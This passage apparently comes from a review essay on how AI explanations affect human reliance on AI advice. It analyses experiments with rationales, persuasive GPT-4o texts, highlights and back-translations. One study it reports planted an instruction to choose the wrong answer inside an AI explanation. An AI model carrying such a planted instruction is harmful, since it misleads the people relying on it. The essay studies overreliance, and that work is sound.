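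People who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they were right on 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. When the researchers added the reasoning and judgements, accuracy rose to 86% where the assistant was right, but fell significantly below the unaided level where it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects in the Theta experiment.

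The evidence that the quotations help is weaker than the evidence of harm. Their overall advantage had a p-value of 0.023 and was the best result among nine forms of assistance, so it may be partly due to chance. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people after more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, while the assistant's full output reduced accuracy.

In another condition, researchers had the assistant make a full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. People were no more likely to be misled than without help, but they were no more accurate either, even when the assistant's usual judgement was right. Contrastive explanations in the ChatGPT study had a similar drawback: people recognised more of its errors but accepted fewer of its correct verdicts. Readers who see two opposing arguments from one AI can tell that the answer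 is in doubt, but they need facts from another source to settle it.

One false claim in that study was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when it argued for the claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when it argued against it. Readers who knew nothing about baseball had no way to choose between the two numbers, but they could have found the answer in a passage that gave the ranking.

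For almost a fifth of the claims in the ChatGPT study, the ten retrieved passages lacked at least one sentence needed to check the claim. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80.4% of the time when the passages were complete and 67.6% when they were not. People who had the passages also did worse when the evidence was incomplete. An AI and a person who read the same incomplete evidence can easily make the same mistake.

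Evidence that appears to support a wrong answer may be especially persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%.

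When the AI was wrong, physicians kept a right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that none of its sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they judged that at least one did. Physicians also made better use of good advice when they saw support for the AI's answer, with a RAIR of 76.9%, compared with 34.0% when they saw none.

These comparisons don't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, because no group saw the answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to rate the sources without regard to whether the answer was correct, but physicians already convinced by the answer might still have read the sources more generously. If the sources did change physicians' minds, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer may be no safer than a second explanation that agrees with the first.

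## What a written rationale adds to a bare prediction

Most of the combinations described so far include a written rationale, so the effect of the rationale alone matters. In the X-ray and Theta experiments, people with a rationale accepted wrong answers somewhat more often than people with a bare prediction, while in the authorship experiment the two groups did about equally well. Earlier, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Three recent experiments test whether this also holds for the fluent explanations that large language models write.

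### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether it matters how persuasively a rationale is written. Their 320 participants judged people described in short tables. Half used facts such as study time, absences and earlier failures to predict whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The other half used census data to judge whether an adult earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money.

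Participants saw a prediction beside each table from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. One group saw only the prediction, and three groups also saw an explanation. For the neutral version, the researchers asked the model only to explain its prediction. For the mildly persuasive version they asked for "a persuasive style", and for the extreme version "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". They used only cases in which all three prompts had produced the same prediction, so the groups differed only in the text they read.

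One of the extreme texts said that a student was "destined to pass" and that to suggest otherwise would be "a baseless attack". The neutral text about the same student listed the low absences, the lack of earlier failures and the wish to go to university.

The neutral explanations were neutral only in tone. They were still one-sided, because all three prompts told the model to answer first and then justify the answer. In one case, the model predicted that a manager who worked 28 hours a week earned more than $108,000. The neutral explanation accounted for the short hours by citing the bonuses and stock options that executives often receive, although the table mentioned neither.

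Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues registered predictions that more persuasive text would lower accuracy, make people follow the AI more often, and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (F(3, 312) = 0.91, p = 0.44), and neither did the link between confidence and accuracy. Reliance, the share of trials on which people followed the AI, did differ (F(3, 312) = 3.15, p = 0.03), though not in the expected order. It was highest with the neutral explanations, the only ones that raised it significantly compared with a bare prediction (p = 0.03). The effect of the mildly persuasive texts was close to significant. Reliance fell with the extreme ones, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

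The experiment can't rule out a small effect on accuracy. With 80 people per condition and 20 answers each, a true difference of three percentage points would have had less than a 50% chance of reaching significance.

Marusich and colleagues compared trials on which the AI was right with trials on which it was wrong, an analysis they had not registered in advance. People with a bare prediction followed right advice noticeably more often than wrong advice. With explanations they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong advice as for right advice. This suggests that explanations made people worse at telling the two apart. But the researchers plotted these rates without testing whether the gap narrowed, and each person saw only about six wrong predictions, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

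Two other exploratory results agree with this but add little evidence. About 30% of participants who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation scored higher than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive text, but the difference was not significant. People also took longer to answer after reading extreme text. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the recorded times leave out most of the reading. A 150-word text would have taken about nine seconds to appear, while people with a bare prediction did not have to wait.

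Unlike most experiments in this field, this one told participants after every answer whether they had been right. Explanations increased reliance on the AI even though participants could have learned from this feedback that it erred on roughly three cases in ten and that a confident explanation didn't guarantee a correct answer.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the tone of the texts changed with the prompt much as it had with GPT-4o. They therefore expect similar results from newer models, though they did not show the new texts to anyone.

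### Screening entries to a competition

An experiment with real competition entries suggests that rationales have the most influence when there is no right answer. Much professional judgement is like this, unlike predicting students' grades or census incomes.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures and helps fund the winners. Its staff normally reject about half of the entries in a first screening. The researchers picked 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care and asked 228 people to pass or fail them. Seventy-two were staff, judges or affiliates of MIT Solve. The other 156 were business students at the University of Washington and members of a training programme for students and recent graduates from low-income backgrounds.

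An entry had to meet five criteria. Experienced screeners regarded three as objective: the venture had to have at least a prototype, address the competition's question and use technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: the application had to be complete, appropriate and intelligible, and it had to be good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time.

GPT-4 judged all 48 applications on each criterion and recommended passing 20. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: without recommendations, with recommendations alone, or with recommendations and a rationale for each criterion. In every condition, screeners could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even those working without recommendations had some AI help available.

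| Condition | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it said "pass" | Agreed when it said "fail" | Entries passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 54% | 78% | 38% | 68% |
| Recommendation alone | 73% | 88% | about 60% | 62% |
| Recommendation and rationale | 75% | 88% | about 65% | 57% |

The bare recommendation raised agreement with the AI by 19 percentage points, and adding the rationale raised it by only two more.

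Rationales significantly increased the AI's influence only when it recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds. Screeners without AI advice passed these entries 76% of the time. A bare recommendation lowered that rate by 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 32 (p = 0.006 for the difference). When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, the reductions were 23 points without a rationale and 20 with one, not a significant difference. Rationales also made no difference when the AI recommended a pass. A reasonable-sounding argument can persuade more easily on subjective grounds because nothing in the application settles whether a venture deserves a reviewer's time, whereas a screener can look up whether it has a prototype.

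The experts, who were MIT Solve staff and judges, were about as susceptible to the AI's rejections as the students were.

Lane and colleagues also report that rationales made screeners significantly stricter overall than bare recommendations did. The test they cite, F(2, 2999) = 14.5, seems to compare all three conditions, so it can't establish a difference between these two. A rough comparison of their pass rates, 62% and 57%, gives a p-value of about 0.02, assuming every decision was independent. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published test suggests.

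The setting may have exaggerated the effect. Screeners had two and a half minutes per entry. The rationales appear to have been about 200 words for each criterion, so reading all five would have taken about four minutes, not counting the application itself. Under that pressure, screeners could do little but trust the argument or ignore it. But people who screen hundreds of applications for a living are often in a hurry too.

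Nobody knows the right answer to a subjective question, so more agreement with the AI isn't necessarily overreliance here. The closest substitute for a right answer was a set of ratings by external judges. Lane and colleagues found that, by those ratings, screeners with bare recommendations selected better entries than both other groups.

Later accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI recommendations with rationales improved screening. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that AI recommendations improved screening with or without rationales, and that rationales brought no further improvement. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of AI in product development, describes a revised version of the original paper, in which bare recommendations improved decisions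 but the same recommendations with rationales did not. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the revision also reports that rationales led screeners to reject more of the entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

Rationales did not improve on bare recommendations in any version. Screeners with rationales seem to have done better than screeners with no AI only in some analyses, which suggests that any difference in quality is modest.

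*Innovating with Generative AI* concludes that organisations should withhold rationales from people who screen ideas. That seems reasonable for such quick decisions, particularly because wrongful rejections are hard to notice when organisations rarely learn what became of the ventures they turned away. The case would be stronger if the researchers had also tested shorter rationales, or rationales shown only after the screener had made a first decision.

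### One recommendation or one per source

An AI may combine several kinds of information, such as photographs and technical data, into one recommendation. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested whether people would use the recommendation more wisely if they could see what the AI concluded from each source separately.

The 240 participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. They saw each car's photographs, specifications and price from a German website. Three car experts had determined the right answers. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from everything together. The last assessment was the AI's overall advice, and it was right on 12 of the 16 cars each person judged.

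Half of the participants saw only the overall advice, and half also saw the two separate assessments. Within each half, some received written explanations and others did not, making four groups of 60. The rates below come from the published shares of trials.

| Shown to participants | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.3% | 61.8% |
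| Overall advice, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Explanations improved accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points across the two forms of advice. The result was only just significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), and the usual two-sided confidence interval extends down to zero.

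The gain came from people following right advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations compared with 69.9% without them (p = 0.007). Overrides of wrong advice fell slightly with explanations, from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). Explanations could still have done harm when the AI was wrong, because each person saw only four wrong recommendations and a rough 95% interval for the effect runs from about 8 points fewer overrides to 4 points more.

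People who saw a separate assessment from each source followed right advice more often (74.7%, compared with 69.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). Both differences were significant. Their final accuracy was 2.2 points higher, but that difference was not significant.

When the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who could see this accepted the AI's advice more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Conflicts between the assessments did not change what people decided. The researchers had expected the separate assessments to be most useful when they conflicted, because a conflict might warn people that the AI's advice was uncertain.

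The participants' mistake was understandable, because they had no way of knowing that agreement between the AI's separate assessments didn't predict its accuracy. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Outside the experiment, two assessments based on different evidence are often more reliable when they agree, so trusting them more would be sensible. The experiment shows that people treat visible agreement as evidence without being told that it is, but it can't show how often this would mislead them with a real system.

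The separate assessments also raise doubt about what makes a rationale persuasive. In the version without explanations, splitting the advice added two one-word verdicts but no reasons. This made people more likely to follow right advice, by about as much as a written explanation did, and increased their following of wrong advice somewhat more than an explanation did. Reasons may be only one of several things that make an AI's answer seem better supported.

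The researchers propose making the display safer by showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of arguing for each side. Nobody has yet tested these ideas in this task.

### Why following the AI more can leave accuracy unchanged

Rationales made people follow the AI more in all three experiments, though in the competition this happened mainly when the AI recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds. None of the experiments produced good evidence that rationales helped people tell right advice from wrong. Marusich and colleagues found no effect on accuracy and the used-car experiment found a small improvement, but these results are easier to reconcile than they look.

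When a question has two possible answers, a person is right either by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the questions, then

change in accuracy = *a* × (increase in following right advice) − (1 − *a*) × (increase in following wrong advice)

The cleanest comparison is between the two groups that saw only the overall advice about a car, because they differed only in whether they also saw a single explanation. With the explanation, people followed right advice 4.0 percentage points more often and wrong advice 3.8 points more often. The AI was right three times in four, so the first increase counted three times as much as the second, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, as in the authorship and hotel-review experiments, accuracy would have risen by only about 0.1 points,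 and with an AI that was usually wrong, it would have fallen.

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on both the student and census data. If an explanation made people 6 points more likely to follow its advice, whether or not the advice was right, accuracy would rise by 2.4 points, which is less than the experiment could reliably detect. Participants in the two experiments may therefore have reacted to explanations in much the same way. For accuracy to stay exactly the same with an AI this accurate, the rate at which people follow wrong advice would have to rise more than twice as much as the rate at which they follow right advice.

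Higher reliance isn't always a fault. In the used-car experiment, participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but no group reached 67%. They overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on only 9.7%, so overriding lowered their accuracy overall.

People who are better at spotting errors, by contrast, would follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, or at least show a wider gap between the two. For the overall advice on cars, that gap was 11.5 points without an explanation and 11.8 points with one. If the aim is only to make people trust a good AI more, stating how often it is right might achieve that with much less reading. It would also give people a reason to trust a poor AI less, which a rationale written by the AI to defend its own answer is unlikely to do.

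## Highlights, written explanations and the cost of checking

In most of the experiments described so far, explanations did little to help people notice that the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues built a task in which one kind of explanation helped a great deal. They expected this because they think people check an AI's answer when checking is easy and a right answer is worth the effort.

### Checking as a choice

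In their account, a person who receives advice from an AI can either rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the advice. People weigh the time and effort of each strategy against what they expect to gain, usually without being aware of it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it lowers the time and effort needed to check whether the AI's answer is right.

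Many explanations don't make an AI's answer easier to check. Someone who wants to check an AI's reasoning about a passage has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) credits Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld with a similar argument, that people working with an AI rarely outperform both the AI alone and unaided people because explanations don't help them verify the answer.

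The account is easy to apply after the fact. When an explanation fails to help, the task may have been too easy or the explanation too hard to follow, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest both reasons for different parts of the study by Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence, because the researchers deliberately varied the effort required.

### Finding the way out of a maze

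Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to choose the only one reachable from the start. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 cells. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in the pilot studies. Participants answered once, with the suggestion in view, so the experiments measured overreliance in the broad sense. Random guessing would match a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time.

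The highlight was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall. The written explanation gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which the reader had to trace through the maze step by step.

The first study had 340 participants; half saw highlights and half saw only predictions. The second added 170 people who saw written directions and compared them with the 170 from the first study who saw highlights. In a later study, 114 people solved the largest mazes, earning a bonus of one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

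The paper reports the estimated effects without a unit. They are almost certainly differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a person accepts a wrong suggestion. One estimate is 41.7 with an interval that extends to 153.8, which is impossible in percentage points but normal for log-odds when one group never made the mistake. The last column converts each estimate into an odds ratio.

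| Overreliance compared | Mazes | People | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only against highlights | Small | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Prediction-only against highlights | Medium | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Prediction-only against highlights | Large | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Prediction-only against highlights, with bonuses | Large | 114 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 11.8 |
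| Written directions against highlights | Medium | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written directions against highlights | Large | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| One-cent against 50-cent bonus | Large | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.7 is large. Someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions on large mazes without an explanation would accept about 15% with highlights. Written directions were no better than a prediction alone at any maze size, although they contained the same path. Larger bonuses also made people more careful, as the account predicts.

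The evidence that highlights help more on harder tasks is weaker. Highlights had a clear effect on large mazes and no clear effect on small ones, but the estimate for small mazes is so uncertain that a rough interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −0.6 to 3.7. People also rarely accepted wrong suggestions on small mazes, which left little for highlights to improve. The comparison with written directions is limited because Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited that group separately instead of assigning participants at random to directions or highlights.

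Training probably made the highlights more useful too. Before the main task, participants practised with the AI and learned after each answer whether it was right. The practice included at least one wrong suggestion, so people with highlights could see what a bad path looked like.

An exploratory study made the errors easier to notice by stopping the line where it met a wall for 16 people and turning it blue from that point on for 15 others. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues reasonably conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. But software that can colour an illegal move has already found the error and could reject the suggestion. The ordinary highlight is the more relevant test because people still had to find the error themselves.

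In the last study, 76 people chose between solving mazes with only a prediction for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up 18.6 more credits for highlights than for written directions (95% interval 9.5 to 27.8), and 17.0 more for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones (5.2 to 28.7). The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but people evidently noticed which explanations saved them work.

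Vasconcelos and colleagues tried the same idea on text before they turned to mazes. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. The effects did not look large, and the researchers stopped early. They blame the task, since many participants said they had skimmed for keywords, and five paragraphs are nearly as easy to skim as one. That may be right, but their evidence for highlights therefore comes entirely from mazes.

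### Judging a tutor's praise

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights on short texts. Its 95 participants (47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online) judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions something specific the student did, preferably the effort, so "good job" does not qualify. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, a written rationale and highlights on the words it identified as meeting this standard.

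Each participant worked through 20 cases in each of five conditions, and the AI was wrong on four of the 20 cases in each condition. The error rates below combine the two groups of participants, and the times exclude extreme values.

| Shown with the praise | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Seconds per case (tutors / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
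| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Highlights | 72% | 15% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Rationale | 77% | 14% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Highlights and rationale | 78% | 12% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Rationales increased overreliance by about 6 percentage points on average (95% interval roughly 2 to 10, derived from the published test), but they also reduced errors when the AI was right. Highlights increased overreliance by about one point, with an interval from 2 points less to 4 points more, so this experiment rules out a large reduction. Neither explanation significantly changed overall accuracy.

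The cost-benefit account fits the results for highlights well. People needed about seven seconds to judge the praise unaided, and looking at an explanation added about five seconds to a case with only a verdict. The explanation took nearly as long as the task itself, so it couldn't make checking easy. The highlights may also have helped least when the AI was wrong. They marked words that met the standard, but three of the AI's four errors in each condition were rejections of good praise, where it presumably found little to mark.

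The harm from rationales is harder to explain by the effort of checking alone. Written directions in the maze were laborious to check, but they left overreliance about the same. A written argument about praise can also persuade. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. A fluent paragraph from GPT-4 may look much more authoritative than a list of turns in a maze.

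### The same weights as colours, text and charts

If persuasion depends partly on format, the same information should have different effects in different formats. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), 283 people predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw a table of facts such as grades, family background and unpaid fees, made a first choice, and then saw the AI's prediction. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact had counted for or against the prediction, shown as red and green highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

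When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 1.5 times as high with highlights (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4), 4.9 times with charts (1.2 to 20.7) and 6.5 times with text (2.0 to 21.7). Spillner and colleagues write that people with text were 6.5 times as likely to switch, which confuses odds with probability. If 36% of people switched without an explanation, odds 6.5 times as high would mean that about 79% switched with text.

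That estimate for text applies to people with no experience of AI. After reading text, they switched to the AI's answer 73% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and 77% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. The text evidently led them to switch without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience did better with text, switching to wrong advice 37% of the time and to right advice 51% of the time. But with charts, the experienced group switched to wrong advice slightly more often (59%) than to right advice (53%). The researchers did not test these breakdowns for significance.

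Some of the difference between highlights and the other formats could come from a change of AI or of participants. People given no explanation and people given highlights took part in a first round, in which the researchers had scripted the AI's predictions and worked out plausible weights for them afterwards. Those given text and charts took part in a second round with a real, deliberately weakened model.

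In the second round, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. All of these participants had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little to gain from reading further. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their first choice. This fits the idea that people put less effort into checking when it seems unlikely to help.

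People spent four times as long on the advice when it came with a text explanation as when it came with none, but the extra reading didn't make them more discerning. Text was also the most persuasive format. The explanations showed only which facts had influenced the prediction, and nothing on the screen could confirm whether the student would graduate.

### Marked words in the news

The most direct test of word-level highlights against a bare prediction comes from a master's thesis at Leiden University. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, asked 70 people whether 25 short news items were true or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was wrong on ten of them. Each participant used five interfaces, with five items in each:

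- no AI
- the AI's verdict and a score for how strongly the model favoured it
- the same, with every word coloured by its SHAP value, which shows how far the word pushed the model towards "true" or "fake"
- the same colours for the 24 most influential words, which participants revealed three at a time
- the gradual colours with a warning that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events

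Colouring the words made almost no difference to how often people followed the AI's advice. The advice was wrong on 140 trials in each condition. People ended with the AI's answer on 85 of these trials when they saw the verdict alone and on 86 when all the words were coloured. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 45 and 46 times respectively, about 45% of the right answers they had started with. When the advice was right, they agreed with it 91.4% and 91.0% of the time.

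The colours may still have had an effect, despite the close figures. If the trials were independent, the interval for overreliance would run from about 11 percentage points less with the colours to 12 points more. The tutoring experiment also showed no clear benefit from marking words, although GPT-4 chose which words of praise to mark there, while SHAP calculated each word's influence on a news classifier here.

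People looked at the screen for a median of 4.0 seconds when all the colours appeared at once, compared with 2.6 seconds when they saw only the verdict. When the colours appeared gradually, the median rose to 7.8 seconds and switches to wrong advice fell from 46 to 31. Yao points out that the delay itself could explain the drop, and the estimated effect is uncertain (odds ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.40 to 1.27).

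With the warning added, people ended with the AI's wrong answer on 52.1% of trials, compared with 60.7% for the verdict alone. This comparison was unplanned, but the thesis's model gives an odds ratio of 0.62, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.89. The warning may have made people generally more sceptical, since they also agreed with correct advice slightly less often (87.6%). A follow-up could test whether the coloured words contribute anything by giving people a warning and an equal delay without them.

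### Translating a text back

In the authorship experiment, rewrites gave readers a text to compare rather than a claim they had to believe. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) also tests a re-rendered text as an aid. In the study, 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish imagined passing on Covid-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they saw the English original and a machine translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer. They then received one of four kinds of help and could change their answer.

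One group saw highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish. Another read a language model's (Llama 3 70B's) short assessment of the translation. A third saw the Spanish translated back into English (a back-translation), so they could compare two English sentences. The last group saw a table of questions about the sentence, such as who had declared a pandemic, with answers from the original and the back-translation. Matching answers were orange and differing ones were blue.

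| Help | Final accuracy | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The last two columns are shares of all answers. People improved significantly with every kind of help except highlights. Those given highlights also reported the greatest mental burden, which is unsurprising because the highlights marked Spanish words that they could not read, so they could not check whether the marks were right.

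The written assessment led people to abandon more right answers than any other aid, and the two aids built on back-translation led them to abandon the fewest. This result fits the cost-benefit account, since comparing two English sentences is much easier than checking an opinion about a Spanish one. The table makes checking even easier by showing the reader which facts to compare.

The published tests overstate how certain the differences are. Each group had about 18 people, but the standard errors match those from treating each group's roughly 360 answers as independent. Even by these lenient tests, the back-translation group was not significantly more accurate than the written-assessment group. No group saw only an AI's verdict on the translation, so the experiment can't show whether back-translation helps people reject a wrong verdict.

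Back-translation can introduce an error that the Spanish didn't contain, or hide one that it did. Ki and colleagues used sentences with deliberately inserted errors, and nine of the ten unsafe translations contained a critical one, such as a changed or missing fact. Such errors are likely to show up in the back-translation, but an awkward tone or a misleading nuance might not.

Even so, a back-translation bears more directly on the question the reader has to answer than a rewrite in an author's style does. It is made from the text the reader is judging, so a wrong fact in the Spanish will usually reappear in the English. The information a rewrite gives is limited by how well the model imitates the author.

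### A proof in a maze, a hint in a text

An exit from a maze is right if an unbroken path leads to it, so an AI can draw such a path if and only if it suggests the right exit. The drawn line works as a proof because it shows everything the answer depends on, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The viewer doesn't need to know how the AI works or whether the line records how it searched.

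A proof also has to be easy to check. The written directions proved just as much as the coloured line, but tracing them through a large maze took so much effort that they were no better than a prediction alone.

A coloured word in a news item supports the claim that the word influenced the model, which can be true even when the verdict is wrong. The same goes for saliency maps on X-rays and SHAP marks on birds. In the Leiden experiment, the AI labelled a true item as fake. Its headline was "Blue-Ringed Octopus Venom Can Kill 26 Adults". The colours can't show whether the venom is that strong. A reader would have to look it up, and the colours don't make that any quicker.

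When checking an answer takes a lot of effort, accepting it is easier. Irons and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiment on news articles about threatened animals, where people given a written explanation were also more willing to accept answers that the AI had synthesised. The result was exploratory, and they offer this only as a possible interpretation.

Text highlights can come closer to proof when the text contains the answer. If someone asks when a treaty was signed and the AI marks the sentence that gives the date, the reader can check the answer in seconds, provided the document is reliable. The abandoned Wikipedia study used highlights of this kind, but a longer document that people couldn't skim would be a fairer test of them.

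Authorship offers nothing comparable to mark, because neither a highlighted semicolon nor a close rewrite can rule out the other author.

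## Whether the harm comes from the combination or from its parts

People who saw two explanations kept the fewest right answers in both the authorship and the bird experiment. Each explanation may do some harm and the two harms may add up, or the harm may come only from showing them together. If the harms add up, removing either explanation makes the tool safer and removing both is safest, but if only the combination does harm, designers can keep either one on its own.

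### The interaction contrast

An experiment can separate these possibilities if it has four groups, which see neither explanation, only the first, only the second, or both. This is a two-by-two design. Bao and colleagues used one, and their RSR scores fit into a square:

| | Without rewrites | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rationale | 0.467 | 0.542 |
| With a rationale | 0.492 | 0.322 |

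In the top row, adding rewrites raised RSR by 0.075. In the bottom row, it lowered RSR by 0.170. The interaction contrast is the difference between those two effects:

both − rationale alone − rewrites alone + neither = 0.322 − 0.492 − 0.542 + 0.467 = −0.245

The contrast is zero when the two effects simply add. If they had added here, the combined group would have scored 0.567, slightly better than any other group.

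Neither Bao and colleagues nor Casolin and colleagues published this contrast, so the values here are calculated from their averages. In the bird experiment, the RSR contrast is 72.7 − 83.7 − 79.3 + 88.8 = −1.5 percentage points, so the loss from the combination was close to the sum of the two separate losses. For RAIR, the contrast is −0.002 in the authorship data and +9.4 points in the bird data.

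At face value, the harm in the authorship task appears only when the explanations are combined, while the harm in the bird task comes from the individual explanations. But 10 of the 24.5 points in the authorship contrast come from the apparent benefits of rationales and rewrites on their own, and those benefits could easily be due to chance. The combined group was only 14.5 points below the group that saw only a prediction.

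### How firmly the data support an interaction

A contrast of four averages is noisier than a difference between two because it includes the sampling error of all four groups. For authorship, the error is calculated from the number of right answers kept, with about 24 people per group and five wrong-advice trials per person. As before, the table gives one version that assumes independent trials and one that assumes a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person. The bird figures come from the published standard deviations between people, which already include any such correlation.

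| Contrast, in percentage points | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship RSR, independent trials | −24.5 | 9.0 | −42 to −7 |
| Authorship RSR, correlation of 0.2 | −24.5 | 12.1 | −48 to −1 |
| Authorship RAIR, correlation of 0.2 | −0.2 | 8.4 | −17 to 16 |
| Birds RSR | −1.5 | 6.8 | −15 to 12 |
| Birds RAIR | +9.4 | 8.0 | −6 to 25 |

The authorship data give at best moderate support for an interaction. A correlation above about 0.23 would bring zero into the interval, and some people trust advice much more than others. The bird data show no sign of an interaction in RSR. Their interval excludes one as large as the authorship estimate but still allows one of 10 or even 15 points. The bird experiment is also not quite a two-by-two design, because its combined group saw marks on the example photographs instead of on the bird they had to name.

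The t-test that Bao and colleagues published covers only the combined group, so it can't show whether the harm comes from the combination or from its parts. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suspects that many reported interactions rest on tests like this, in which one effect is significant and another is not.

Small experiments also overestimate the interactions they find. With a standard error of 12 points, an estimate must be about 24 points or more to be significant. If the true authorship interaction were 10 points, every significant estimate would be more than twice that size. The estimate from the published data is almost exactly at the significance threshold, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller effect.

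The answer can also depend on the scale. Suppose that people resist wrong advice 90% of the time with a bare prediction, 80% with either explanation alone and 67% with both. In percentage points, adding the two separate effects predicts 70%, so the combination is 3 points worse than expected. In odds, each explanation alone reduces resistance from 9:1 to 4:1. Applying that proportional reduction twice predicts 64%, so 67% is better than expected. The authorship and bird results don't depend on the scale. In log-odds, the RSR contrasts are about −1.0 for authorship and +0.1 for birds.

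### Four more experiments with all four conditions

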